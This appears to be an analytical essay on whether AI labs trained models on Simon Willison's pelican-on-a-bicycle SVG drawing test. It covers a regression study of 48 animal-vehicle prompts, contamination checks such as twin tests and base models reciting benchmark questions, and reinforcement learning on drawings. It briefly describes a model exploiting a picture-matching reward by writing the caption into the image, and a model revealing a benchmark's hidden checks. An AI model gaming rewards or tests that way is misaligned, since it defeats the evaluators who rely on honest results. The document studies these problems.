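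This defence is weakest when it treats models from different generations as one family. Astra and Sol are both OpenAI models, but OpenAI could have trained Astra on far more SVG than Sol. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into a general index of model ability, on which Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 61, as Willison reported the day before he made the grid. Luna scored 52, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Luna*. The pelicans, by contrast, suggested that Astra was well ahead of Sol. The index may have missed a real improvement, since Willison thinks that the leading models of late 2026 are generally much better at visual design than their predecessors, but that is an improvement in drawing rather than in general problem solving. The argument from equal practice therefore holds fully for comparisons between settings of one model, less well for comparisons between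 sizes, and hardly at all for comparisons between generations.

### Two years of the same picture

A fixed prompt also produces a record that anyone can compare side by side. Willison has pelicans from October 2024 and from November 2026, drawn in response to the same words. Readers can see for themselves that an early model failed to put the bird on the bicycle, whereas checking a model's score on a mathematics benchmark would require the questions, the answers and a good deal of mathematics.

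The record also includes models that testers may no longer be able to run. The proposal to give fresh problems to both old and new models works only while the old ones are available. If a company withdraws a model, testers can't give it a new problem such as a pelican-shaped crossword, but its pelican drawing is still on Willison's blog.

The fixed prompt is also somewhat useful as a routine. Willison calls it a "hello world" exercise, after the trivial first program that people write in a new programming language. It gets him to try each model and gives him a rough idea of what a simple task costs. It also confirms that the model can produce valid SVG, which he says matters more for the small models that run on his laptop.

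But only the prompt has stayed constant. Willison runs some models through their makers' services, some through a reseller, and some in compressed form on his laptop. He has sometimes run a model three times and kept the best drawing. Effort settings have also changed, and any training the labs have done on the task will have improved the later drawings. The record is therefore good evidence that models draw better pelicans than they did in 2024, but much weaker evidence of why they improved.

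Checking by eye also gets harder as the drawings improve. Nearly everyone can agree on whether a pelican is sitting on a bicycle, but they may not agree on which of two competent drawings is better. Willison preferred Qwen's flamingo, which wore sunglasses and a bow tie, to the one from Claude Opus 4.7, which he found a little dull. A Hacker News reader thought the Claude flamingo was "waaaay better". When Willison posted Claude Fable 5.1's best pelican in September 2026, another reader called the test "a solved benchmark" and asked for an animated version. If that reader is right, the record will be of little use for judging future models.

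### Keeping both kinds of test

One Hacker News reader proposed a compromise in which some benchmarks evolve alongside the models and others never change. The reader doubted that a single test could provide both historical stability and resistance to training. These goals conflict because comparing this year's drawings directly with last year's requires keeping the task the same, which gives labs time to train for it if the task is public.

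Keeping the problem secret is a partial solution, and a few people reuse the same unpublished problem for years. One reader has a half-finished program and a very large planning document, and tells each new model to finish everything in the plan. The reader never publishes the results. This test is stable and hard to train for, but nobody else can check it. The reader also can no longer use it to compare recent models, because they all do it almost perfectly.

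Tom Gally's website *Pelican-bicycle alternatives* (2026) falls between a single fixed prompt and a supply of fresh problems. It has thirty fixed prompts, including an octopus operating a pipe organ, a lobster polishing a harp and an orchid supporting a pergola. Gally's project ran them on models in 2025 and reran the first ten on newer models before the page went up, so readers can compare results on those ten across the two years. Few of the prompts involve riding anything, so they check for category training better than another animal on another vehicle would. The page has tags meant to keep AI companies' crawlers from using it for training. Crawlers may ignore the tags, but companies also have less reason to train on thirty obscure prompts than on one famous one.

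Willison has moved towards the compromise himself. He announced "a new pelican benchmark" in *Trying out Gemini 3 Pro with audio transcription* (November 2025) and still runs the old prompt.

The fixed test is better for examining one model closely. A developer deciding whether to pay for a higher effort setting can run the same prompt at each setting, preferably several times, and it doesn't matter whether the model has seen the prompt before. The test can also serve as a quick check that a new model works at all, and as a public record that people without technical knowledge can follow.

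The changing test is for ranking models from different labs and deciding whether a new generation is better at unfamiliar problems. It takes more work to run, because older models have to take it too and someone has to keep inventing problems, so it makes sense to save it for questions we can't answer with the fixed test.

The pelican grid put Astra far ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, while the general index put them level. But that index also relies on established benchmarks that labs can prepare for. A tester could give both models a batch of new problems, only some of which involve drawing. If Astra did better only on the drawing problems, the grid result reflected an improvement in drawing. If it did better across the batch, the grid had detected a broader improvement that the index missed.

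## Have labs trained on the prompt, and how could anyone tell?

Probably no major lab has trained heavily on the pelican prompt alone. The best evidence is Castillo's study, but it could easily have missed a small amount of such training. It also could not have detected training that all the labs did equally, or training on SVG drawing in general.

Contamination is easier to establish than deliberate tuning. Willison says he is sure that bad pelicans have ended up in the web crawls that labs train on, but he doubts that anyone at a lab has tuned a model specifically for this task. People who work on models certainly know the prompt. In a post that Willison quoted, researchers who study the inner workings of models said they had examined an SVG of a pelican on a bicycle and found internal features for "bike", "wheels" and "feet". Their work doesn't show that any lab trained a model on the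 prompt.

### Forty-eight combinations

Castillo wrote 48 prompts, all worded almost exactly like Willison's, by combining eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat). He included flamingos and herons because they resemble pelicans, and whales because they don't.

He gave each prompt three times to seven models, four from American companies (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) and three from Chinese ones (DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.7-Max). He requested the same reasoning effort for all of them. He asked again if a model returned no drawing or a broken one, which happened 11 times in 1,008 drawings.

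A *model judge* is an AI model that scores other models' outputs. Castillo's judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and the coherence of the action from 1 to 5, and he averaged the three ratings. He also had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite list what it saw in each picture and which way the animal faced.

Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, behind cats, whales, raccoons, herons and antelopes. Bicycles ranked fifth of the six vehicles, almost level with planes. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations. Castillo also looked through the pictures himself. Only one pelican on a bicycle, GLM-5.2's first attempt, seemed even slightly better than the same model's other pictures.

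As Castillo points out, these rankings can't rule out training, because some things are harder to draw than others. To draw a bicycle, a model has to make the wheels match, join the frame to both axles and find room for pedals, a seat and handlebars. The judge found a part missing or disconnected in two thirds of the attempts. A lab could train a model on pelicans on bicycles for months, and the model might still draw them worse than cats in boats.

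### Adjusting for difficulty

Castillo therefore used regression, a statistical method, to estimate how hard each combination is for the labs as a group and how well each lab draws overall. The regression also estimates whether each lab does better than those two estimates predict on pelicans, on bicycles, and on the two together. The table below shows the arithmetic with invented scores for one lab.

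| Drawing | This lab | Average lab | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pelican on a bicycle | 3.9 | 3.2 | +0.7 |
| Pelican on another vehicle | 4.0 | 3.7 | +0.3 |
| Another animal on a bicycle | 3.8 | 3.4 | +0.4 |
| Another animal on another vehicle | 4.2 | 4.0 | +0.2 |

The lab's general lead, measured on drawings with neither pelicans nor bicycles, is 0.2 points. Its lead is 0.1 points larger on other drawings of pelicans and 0.2 points larger on other drawings of bicycles. If there were no effect specific to the pair, it should lead by 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5 points on pelicans on bicycles. It leads by 0.7, so its pair effect is +0.2. A tester who looked only at this lab's own scores would miss this effect, because its pelicans on bicycles score lower than its unrelated drawings.

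In the real data, the labs' pelican effects ranged from −0.11 to +0.14 points, and none was statistically significant. The bicycle effects ranged from −0.18 for Grok 4.5 to +0.27 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GLM-5.2 had the largest pair effect, at +0.35.

Gemini's bicycle effect was the only one of the 21 estimates that was significant at the usual 5% level. Its p-value was 0.022, meaning that if a lab had no true effect, a result at least that far from zero would occur 2.2% of the time. But 21 tests at the 5% level should produce about one false alarm. Castillo corrected for this with a stricter threshold of about 0.002, and Gemini's result is far from meeting it. GLM-5.2's pair effect has a p-value of 0.12. If we treat the seven labs as independent, at least one pair effect that extreme would occur by chance about 59% of the time.

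Castillo found no sign that any of these labs had singled out the pelican prompt. The work impressed Willison, who wrote that he had only been "randomly spot-checking" other creatures, far less diligently than Castillo.

### How large a boost could the study have missed?

Castillo says that his 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.6 points on average, and that the test won't detect a smaller boost. But his p-values imply narrower intervals for some effects, about ±0.23 for Gemini's bicycle effect and ±0.44 for GLM-5.2's pair effect, so ±0.6 could be the average only for the pair effects. The study was therefore fairly sensitive to a lab improving all its pelicans or all its bicycles, but much less sensitive to a lab improving only pelicans riding bicycles.

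This matters because a boost of 0.2 points might make one lab's pelican look better than another's. The width of an interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of drawings, so Castillo would need nine times as many, or about 9,000, to get from ±0.6 to ±0.2. Starting from ±0.44, he would need about five times as many. Even then, a true boost of 0.2 would reach significance only about half the time, and raising that to 80% would require roughly doubling the number of drawings again.

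Most of the uncertainty in a pair effect comes from the famous combination itself, because each lab drew it only three times. A tester could get the same precision as repeating the whole grid nine times, for less money, by collecting about 80 drawings from each lab for each of the four rows in the table above. That would take about 2,200 drawings for seven labs and cost perhaps 175 dollars at Castillo's prices.

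More drawings wouldn't remove every ambiguity, because a model may just be unusually good at certain combinations. Castillo noticed that GLM-5.2 also drew "a pretty cool heron on a skateboard". Calculating a pair effect for each of GLM-5.2's 48 combinations would help. If a dozen others were as large as +0.35, there would be no reason to suspect training on the pelican.

The judge is another weak point. Castillo didn't check how often it gave the same picture the same score twice. A Hacker News reader who browsed the results doubted that the plane in one of GPT's whale drawings deserved the full marks the judge gave it. A bias towards one lab's style wouldn't matter much, because it would raise all of that lab's scores. It would be more serious if the judge couldn't tell a good bicycle from a mediocre one, because that would make any real boost look smaller.

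Models often interpreted "plane" as a flat surface and drew the animal standing on it. Gemini found no vehicle in 25 of the 168 plane drawings. The regression accounts for this if every lab's models made the mistake equally often. If one lab's models made it more often, that lab's scores on vehicles other than bicycles would fall and its bicycle effect would look too large.

Training on the prompt is harder to detect if every lab has done it. If every lab had gained half a point on pelicans on bicycles this way, both scores in the top row of the table would rise by 0.5 and the difference between them would still be 0.7. The regression would underestimate the difficulty of drawing a pelican on a bicycle by half a point. Castillo's method therefore detects only labs that trained on the prompt more than their rivals did.

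Category training also goes undetected, as Castillo acknowledges, because it raises the scores in all four rows of the table together, and the regression counts the improvement as part of the lab's general lead.

### Signs of a memorised picture

Drawing the same composition every time might also be a sign that a model has memorised a picture. In Castillo's study, all 21 drawings of a pelican on a bicycle, from all seven labs, faced right. This was the only combination for which every drawing faced the same way.

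But 60% of all the drawings faced right, including 81% of those with bicycles and 78% of those with pelicans. Pelicans on scooters and antelopes on scooters each faced right 20 times out of 21. We can estimate how surprising the unanimous result is by leaving out pelicans on bicycles and combining the tendencies of the other pelican and bicycle drawings (adding their log odds). We would then expect about 87% of pelicans on bicycles to face right, and all 21 to do so about 6% of the time. That's a little odd, but it is also one of many patterns that people might have noticed.

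Several Hacker News readers offered a better explanation than memorised pelicans for why models draw the bicycle facing right. A bicycle's chain and gears are on its right side, so sellers and enthusiasts photograph it from that side, with the front wheel pointing to the right of the picture. Models have learned from many such photographs. People drawing from memory seem to have the opposite habit. One reader recalled an art project in which almost 400 people drew bicycles and about three quarters of the bicycles faced left.

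Castillo also looked for recurring objects. Every picture of a flamingo in a boat included a sun, 38% of cats on bicycles had a basket, and 38% of otters on planes wore scarves. Some objects also recurred in the pictures of pelicans on bicycles, but no more than in other combinations.

A reader noticed that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro drew most of their animals on top of the plane but put the otters in a seat by the window. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, is known for testing image generators with an otter on a plane using wifi, and the models may have picked up his otter from the web. This is only a hint, because there were just three drawings per model and the raccoons sometimes got a seat too. It suggests that contamination by a famous prompt might change a drawing's composition without necessarily improving it.

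Another reader asked models to draw a bird and a means of transport without specifying which, to see whether they would choose a pelican and a bicycle. The results included some attractive penguins on skateboards. This test has the advantage of needing no judge, but it could miss a lab that had trained its model to draw a good pelican only when asked for one.

### Adding older models

A tester could extend Castillo's study to look for training that all the labs share. Nobody could have trained for the pelican test before Willison published the prompt on 25 October 2024. The tester could give all 48 prompts to models from before that date and check whether drawings of pelicans on bicycles have improved more since then than drawings of the other combinations.

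Suppose that between the old models and the new ones, unrelated drawings improved by 1.5 points, drawings of other pelicans by 1.7 and drawings of other bicycles by 1.6. Pelicans on bicycles should then have improved by about 1.8 points (1.5 + 0.2 for the pelican + 0.1 for the bicycle). If they improved by 2.2, the extra 0.4 would suggest that labs had trained on the prompt, or that their models had learned from drawings of pelicans on bicycles on the web. The effect would show even if every lab had trained on the prompt equally, because the old models had no such training.

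The old models drew so badly that the judge may give nearly everything from 2024 a 1. The hardest combinations would then have the most room to improve, and the pelican on a bicycle is one of the hardest, so the tester should compare it with combinations that the old models drew equally badly. Asking the judge to choose the better of two drawings might also work better than asking for a rating, since the judge can still tell which of two very bad drawings is better.

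Some old models are no longer available from the companies that made them, but Willison's original 16 included versions of Meta's Llama, which anyone can download and keep. The comparison would still miss training on animals riding vehicles in general, because all 48 combinations would improve. To detect that training, the tester would need to add quite different drawings, such as one Hacker News reader's test of a chessboard seen from an angle.

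### What a single drawing can prove

Before Castillo, the evidence was mostly single drawings. Willison had good drawings of a flamingo on a unicycle from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and an opossum on an e-scooter from GLM-5.1. But a sloth on a skateboard, also from the Qwen model, was barely recognisable.

The sloth example came from the Hacker News user Topfi, who also reported that Grok 4 Fast drew a fairly good pelican but drew a mushroom in a rowboat badly. Topfi couldn't say whether the labs had trained for the test on purpose or had just failed to clean their data.

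The uncertainty in Castillo's results implies that luck typically moves a single drawing's score about half a point above or below the regression's prediction. To interpret a sloth drawing, the tester has to compare a pelican and a sloth from the suspected model with a pelican and a sloth from another model, which shows how much harder sloths are to draw. With one drawing of each, the result is uncertain by about ±2 points on a 1-to-5 scale. With eight of each, the tester would detect a one-point difference about 80% of the time.

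Willison had the same problem when he gave the pelican prompt to 21 compressed copies of one small Granite model, with file sizes from 1.2 to 6.34 gigabytes. The larger files preserve more of the original model and should produce better drawings, but he could see no pattern. Of the six drawings he described, the one from the smallest file had the best bicycle. All the drawings were terrible, so compression may have had little quality to remove, but anyone comparing just two of the files could have reached the wrong conclusion.

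A good flamingo is therefore weak evidence that a lab didn't train for the test, because only a disastrous one would have suggested that it did. The evidence is even weaker because flamingos resemble pelicans and unicycles resemble bicycles, so training on the famous prompt might well improve drawings of both. The opossum is a better check in that respect, though it can't rule out category training.

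The sloth is more informative, because the failure was large enough to detect from a single drawing. Topfi also hadn't searched for an animal that Qwen draws badly, but used an example from Willison, who had said he was looking forward to a model that drew a great pelican and then "a terrible sloth riding a skateboard". However, Topfi did choose the model, and a small model may draw some animals very badly without any special training on others.

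Castillo's study doesn't resolve this, because he tested Qwen3.7-Max and Grok 4.5 rather than the two models Topfi suspected. Running his 48 prompts on the suspected models would take 288 drawings and cost about $23 at the study's average price. Nobody seems to have done this yet, though it is probably the most useful cheap experiment left to run.

OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin denied deliberate tuning for the prompt, in a statement Willison quoted in November 2025. His denial deserves some weight because he made it publicly, under his own name, and colleagues could have contradicted him. Castillo's results for GPT-5.6 Terra agree with it. But the denial came eight months before the study, covers one company, and concerns only deliberate tuning, so it doesn't rule out that pelicans from the web are in OpenAI's training data.

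### Twin tests

Researchers have had the same worry about mathematics and programming tests, where answers are either right or wrong and don't have to be judged the way drawings do. They usually write new questions that are as hard as the public ones and compare models' scores on the two sets. A model that has learned the public questions should do worse on the new ones.

The best-known early example is GSM1k, a set of 1,000 new arithmetic problems commissioned in 2024 to match GSM8K, the public test of school mathematics. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, the researchers matched the two sets on the share of people who solved the problems, the number of steps and the size of the answers. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time dropped little or not at all. Models that were more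 likely to generate GSM8K questions word for word tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of about 0.6.

Scores may also drop because the new problems are harder in some way that nobody thought to match, or because a model has adapted to the style of the old ones. *Excess Separability* therefore proposes checking first whether superficial features are enough to tell the two sets apart. If they are, the sets aren't matched closely enough.

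GSM-Symbolic, a later test, shows how easily a twin can go wrong. It consists of 50 variants of each of 100 GSM8K questions, with the names and numbers changed. Its makers tested 25 models, found that scores consistently dropped, and concluded that language models lack genuine reasoning. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the models. They accounted for the 50 variants of each question not being independent, and found a significant change in only 8 models. The variants also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what the makers had said. When they adjusted for this, the change remained significant in only 4 of the 8.

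One way to tell familiarity from difficulty is to apply the same changes to tests of different ages. *GSM-SEM* (2026) describes a method for rewriting questions so that the meaning changes but the answer stays the same. Rewriting lowered scores by about 5% on a selection from BIG-Bench Hard (2022), by a negligible amount on LogicBench, a less popular test from mid-2024, and not at all on a test from November 2025. If rewriting only made questions harder, scores on the newest test should have dropped too. The three tests differ in more than age, but this is the pattern we would expect if models had learned the older questions.

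The largest recent drops in score come from programming. The makers of DeepSWE wrote its 113 software engineering tasks from scratch, which limits contamination, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. In October 2026 Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code of 89 of these tasks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on both versions. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on the original tasks to 62.5% on the changed ones, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

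These drops suggest that both models had adapted to the original tasks, but part of each drop may come from edits that made the tasks harder. Testing a model that finished training before DeepSWE appeared would help separate the two causes. If its score also fell by about 15 points, the edits would explain the drops.

Castillo's study is a kind of twin test with 47 imperfect twins, and it uses the average lab's results to estimate how much harder or easier each one is. GSM1k's makers measured difficulty by testing people, who hadn't trained on GSM8K. For the pelican, testers could use models from before October 2024 instead. They could look for a few combinations that those models drew exactly as badly as they drew a pelican on a bicycle, keep them private, and give them to each new model alongside the pelican prompt.

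### Catching a model reciting the test

Twin tests give indirect evidence, but researchers can sometimes catch a model repeating the test itself. Qin and colleagues gave four base models (models trained to continue text but not yet trained as assistants) a few solved examples and one question from a public test, then let them keep writing after the answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out other questions from the same test. Across all its outputs, it reproduced 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, along with their official solutions, and in one case it copied the misspelling "examble". DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9% of them.

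The researchers then marked every recited question as wrong. ERNIE's average score over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. This correction is harsh, since a model might have solved some of those questions anyway, but DeepSeek's model lost only 1.5 points.

They also found signs of recall in a finished model. One task in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach, and hidden checks limit the range of each voice. When the researchers asked Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges, although the task doesn't mention them. Prompted this way, it stated what appeared to be hidden rules on 34 of 66 tasks, compared with 6 for its predecessor, Kimi K3. An automatic judge counted these cases, so the exact numbers are less certain than the evidence from ERNIE's word-for-word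 copies.

A tester could try something similar with pelicans. Willison has published the code of many drawings, so the tester could give a base model one of his pages, cut off after a drawing, and let it continue. If it produced the next pelican with the same coordinates, it must have been trained on that drawing or a copy. This would work only on base models that anyone can download, and only for published pelicans. If a lab had commissioned its own, a model could reproduce one exactly and nobody outside the lab would recognise it.

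## Does skill at drawing still go with skill at other problems?

A much stronger model usually still draws better than a weaker one. Among the strongest models, though, drawing has become a poor guide to general ability, and researchers have shown that training on drawing alone can greatly improve a weak model's drawing. Both findings are a problem for the pelican test, even if nobody has trained a model on the pelican itself.

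### How Willison lost confidence

Willison found that better models drew better pelicans for about a year after October 2024, but there were exceptions even then. In July 2025 Grok 4 scored 73 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of OpenAI's o3. When Willison showed it the pelican it had drawn, it described a bird-like creature resembling a duck or a chick. That October, according to *159 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”*, Willison paid $1.10 for a GPT-5 pro drawing that took over six minutes and looked much like the one from the far cheaper GPT-5. In November the model considered "best" changed five times. Willison thought Gemini 3 drew the best pelican of these models, but most practitioners preferred Claude Opus 4.5 for the next couple of months.

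The link between drawing skill and general usefulness clearly broke on 16 April 2026, when Alibaba and Anthropic released new models on the same morning. Willison ran a compressed, 20.9-gigabyte copy of Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on his MacBook, and it drew a bicycle with a correctly shaped frame. Claude Opus 4.7 got the frame wrong, then made a different mistake with the frame when he raised its thinking level to the maximum. He very much doubted that the compressed Qwen model was more powerful or useful than Opus 4.7, and concluded that "even that loose connection to utility has been broken".

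In the simple statistical model used earlier, an AI model two standard deviations less able than its rival draws the better pelican about once in 430 tries if both have had equal practice, and about once in ten if practice varies as much as ability. The upset therefore points towards unequal practice, but it is limited evidence because Willison has compared so many pelicans that he was likely to see a few improbable results eventually.

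In May Willison said the Qwen result mainly showed that the pelican had "firmly exceeded its limits as a useful benchmark". In July he called the connection between drawing and general ability "mostly severed", because GLM-5.2 had outclassed both GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 at drawing, and he didn't consider GLM a model of Fable's class. By September his view was milder, and he wrote that the connection didn't seem to hold as strongly as it had in 2025.

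### Checking the drawings against a general index

Willison judges both the drawings and the models' usefulness himself, so it helps to compare his opinions with a score he doesn't control. In November 2026 Google published Artificial Analysis scores for its Gemini 4 models: 61 for Neon, 60 for Carbon and 54 for Hydrogen. In *163 posts tagged “pelican-riding-a-bicycle”*, Willison compared the models' pelican drawings at low, medium and high effort, and ranked Carbon's best, then Neon's, then Hydrogen's.

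Carbon and Neon rank in the opposite order on drawing from their order on the index, but they are only a point apart on the index, which is too little to mean much. Both score well above Hydrogen on the index, and both drew better than it did. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to Neon, which has an "xhigh" setting that Carbon lacks. At that setting, Neon added a beach road, a sailboat and a fish in the basket to its pelican drawing.

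Large differences on the index do show up in the drawings. Mistral Large 3, from the French company Mistral, scored 9 and drew a pelican that Willison called terrible. Its successor scored 38 in October 2026 and drew a good one, although both pedals were in front of the frame. Later that month Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, and its pelican was "pretty solid" but had both legs on the same side of the frame. Going by Willison's descriptions, 29 points at the bottom of the scale transformed the pelican, while 17 points further up made little difference. (Scores from different months need some care. GPT-6 Astra had 61 points in early September and 53 in late October, presumably because Artificial Analysis had revised the index.)

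Part of the weakening is therefore probably a side effect of comparing similar models. Suppose drawing and ability have a correlation of 0.89 across all models. Among models whose ability varies half as much, the correlation would be about 0.7, even with no change to the test. A tester who looks only at each month's leading models is working with such a group. This can't explain the Qwen upset, however, because a compressed laptop model and Anthropic's latest release presumably differed widely in ability.

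The GLM models are harder to reconcile with a strong link between drawing and other skills. GLM-5.2's pelican was better than those of stronger American models in July, but in November Willison described GLM-5.4's best attempt as "not great to be honest". He also noticed a stark change between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, from a distinctive style to one much like that of OpenAI's and Anthropic's pelicans. If GLM-5.4 is better overall than its predecessors, as one would expect, then Z.ai's models got worse at drawing pelicans while improving at other things. A change in training would explain both the new style and the worse drawings, but we can't confirm that from the pictures alone.

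### What happens across many models

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran the closest thing to a systematic test in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*. They gave models thousands of drawing prompts, including 3,200 about combining objects correctly, such as putting the right colour on the right object or drawing three apples and four bananas. A model judge scored those drawings out of 100. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned on came first, followed by o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and the small Qwen-2.5-7B. Chen and colleagues considered this ranking close to the models' general standing, especially in programming, and called SVG drawing "a reliable indicator of broader model competence".

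This supports Willison's early impression, but the ranking was compared with the models' "perceived general capabilities", a loose standard. There were also exceptions, such as OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which scored 46.7 on the combination prompts, slightly below the older GPT-4o's 48.3.

*VCode* (2025) reports a similar pattern on a different task. Models redrew pictures as SVG, and the researchers measured how well questions about the original picture could be answered from the drawing. GPT-5 did best with 46.8, compared with 61.7 for the original pictures, and in general the models that reasoned better drew more faithfully. But Claude Opus 4's score rose from 41.7 to 54.0 when the researchers let it revise its drawings and gave it visual aids. That gain is larger than the gap between Opus and GPT-5, and it came without any change to the underlying model.

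Simple drawings are probably the least informative. *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of models that write code for visual tasks, warns that a high score on standard icons may reflect memorised basic shapes. A model can reproduce a very good envelope icon from memory and still be unable to arrange unfamiliar objects.

Chen and colleagues also produced the best counterexample to their own conclusion. After they trained Qwen-2.5-7B on drawing, its score on the combination prompts rose from 8.8 to 60.8, passing DeepSeek-R1's 57.4. This small model is very unlikely to have also overtaken DeepSeek-R1 at general problem solving. Drawing was a reasonable indicator of competence as long as none of the models being compared had been trained much on it.

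### Why the link existed

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. The simplest explanation is that the tests share a common factor, a general ability that each model has at a single level and each test depends on to some extent. Zhang and colleagues took the 61 models and 24 tests described earlier and gave every model the same practice for each test. A single factor then explained 86% of the variation in the scores, and 93% within one family of models.

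Without the equal practice, one factor still dominated, but others also mattered. The researchers suggest that these may reflect which tasks each model had already trained on.

Equal practice can have a large effect on a single test. One of the 24 tests, NQ-Open, asks factual questions without offering answer choices. At first, its ranking of the models agreed little with the other tests' rankings. The average Kendall's tau was 0.23, which means that NQ-Open and another test put a pair of models in the same order about 62% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. After equal practice, the average rose to 0.74, or about 87% of pairs. NQ-Open had depended on the same general ability as the other tests, but differences in preparation had hidden this. The same may be true of the pelican test.

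Practice doesn't seem to create the common factor. Zhang and colleagues could predict a base model's results after practice from how well it predicted ordinary text beforehand. But the 86% figure probably overstates how much models of similar strength have in common, because the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and nearly any test will rank the smallest below the largest. Also, none of the 24 tests involved drawing.

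Research on models' internal activity gives a more direct reason to expect a link between drawing and other skills. Willison summarises Anthropic's work on features, patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts. The feature that responds to the eyes of a face made from typed characters also responds to eyes in SVG code and in prose in several languages. A circle in SVG activates it only when it is part of something like a face. When the researchers suppressed a "smile" feature, the model turned a smiley into a frown.

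A model therefore draws with some of the same knowledge that it uses to read and write, and knowing more about bicycles helps it draw them. But a person can learn to draw a convincing bicycle without getting better at repairing one, and practice at drawing likewise won't necessarily improve everything else a model does with that knowledge.

### Google's lead in drawing

Category training improves drawing by an amount that general ability doesn't predict. When some models get more of it than others, the correlation between drawing and general ability weakens, as the earlier calculation showed. Google is the most likely example of a lab that trains this way. In his May 2026 talk, Willison joked that there was "zero chance" of a lab training for such a ridiculous task. A few slides later, he reached Jeff Dean's February animation of animals on vehicles and conceded that the labs might have been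 paying attention after all.

If Google has trained heavily on SVG, its cheaper models should draw better than their general ability would suggest. One comparison offers some support for this. In September, Claude Fable 5.1 took nearly 14 minutes and $3.30 to draw the best pelican Willison had seen from an Anthropic model, but he thought it had far less flair than the one from Gemini 3.7 Flash, one of Google's fast, inexpensive models. However, he hadn't asked for flair, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen later drew rather plain pelicans at its ordinary settings, so Google's advantage may be partly a matter of style.

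Outsiders don't know what Google's training involved, but published research shows several ways to train a model towards particular tests. One is to choose its initial training documents by their similarity to the test questions. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that turns test questions and a sample of web documents into lists of numbers, so that similar texts have similar lists. The researchers score each document by its closeness to the questions, then train a small program to predict these scores for billions of other documents, and keep those with high scores. If the chosen tests included SVG drawing, the method would presumably favour pages with SVG code, giving the model extra training in drawing even if nobody deliberately added a pelican.

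Next, the lab can train the model on prompts paired with finished SVG files, teaching it to predict each token of the file, which *Reason-SVG* (2025) describes as a standard technique. But *Rendering-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Vector Graphics Generation* (2025) points out that this training gives the model no feedback on how its code looks as a picture. A wheel in the wrong place may be only one wrong digit in the code. The paper therefore adds a stage in which the model learns from pictures of its own drawings.

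### Training a model on its own drawings

Chen and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

1. The model reads a caption, such as "A person on surfboard riding on a small wave", and writes several different SVG files for it.
2. Ordinary graphics software turns each file into a picture. If a file doesn't work, its reward is zero.
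3. SigLIP, a model trained to match pictures with descriptions, converts the caption and each picture into lists of numbers. The more similar the two lists are, the higher the reward.
4. The training program compares each drawing's reward with the average for the group.
5. It adjusts the model so that the code of above-average drawings becomes more likely and the code of below-average drawings less likely. It limits the size of each adjustment, then moves on to another caption.

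The arithmetic is short. The similarity in the third step is a cosine, which ranges from −1 to 1.

```
reward = (1 + cosine) / 2, or 0 if the file does not render
advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
```

The advantage determines how strongly the training encourages or discourages a drawing. Suppose the model writes four files. One fails to render and earns 0, and the others earn 0.50, 0.54 and 0.56. The average is 0.40, so the broken file has an advantage of −1.7 and the others have 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7. The model mainly learns to write files that work. Later in training, all four files render, earning 0.50, 0.54, 0.56 and 0.60. Their advantages are −1.4, −0.3, 0.3 and 1.4, so the model now learns from small differences between the pictures.

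A lab can train a model to draw without giving it good drawings to copy. Chen and colleagues needed only about 95,000 captions, half for photographs and half for illustrations. A lab could easily write captions about animals on vehicles.

A model can exploit this method by writing the caption inside the picture instead of drawing what it describes, so Chen and colleagues removed text-related images from the training data. Qwen's winning pelican in April had "Pelican on a Bicycle!" written on the ground, and its flamingo had a caption too. Training with a picture-matching reward might encourage such labels, but they are only weak evidence that Qwen was trained this way. One of Google's small models had put a title above its pelican in September 2025, and a model could have learned to add captions from illustrated books.

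The table shows how much the training changed the Qwen model, with two other models for comparison. "Colour" is the score for giving objects the right colours, and "total count" is the score for drawing the right total number of objects.

| Model | Colour | Total count | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B before training | 7.1 | 42.6 | 8.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B after training | 84.3 | 63.4 | 60.8 |
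| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 | 83.5 | 57.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 90.5 | 94.9 | 84.8 |

Training did more than increase how often the model made good drawings that it could already make by chance. Chen and colleagues had an early version of the model and several later versions each make the same number of drawings for a caption, then compared the best drawing from each. The early version did worse, but the gap shrank as the number of drawings rose. By extrapolation, the gap would close only when each version made between a million and a hundred million drawings. In earlier research on mathematics, the benefit of similar training disappeared at between a hundred and a thousand attempts.

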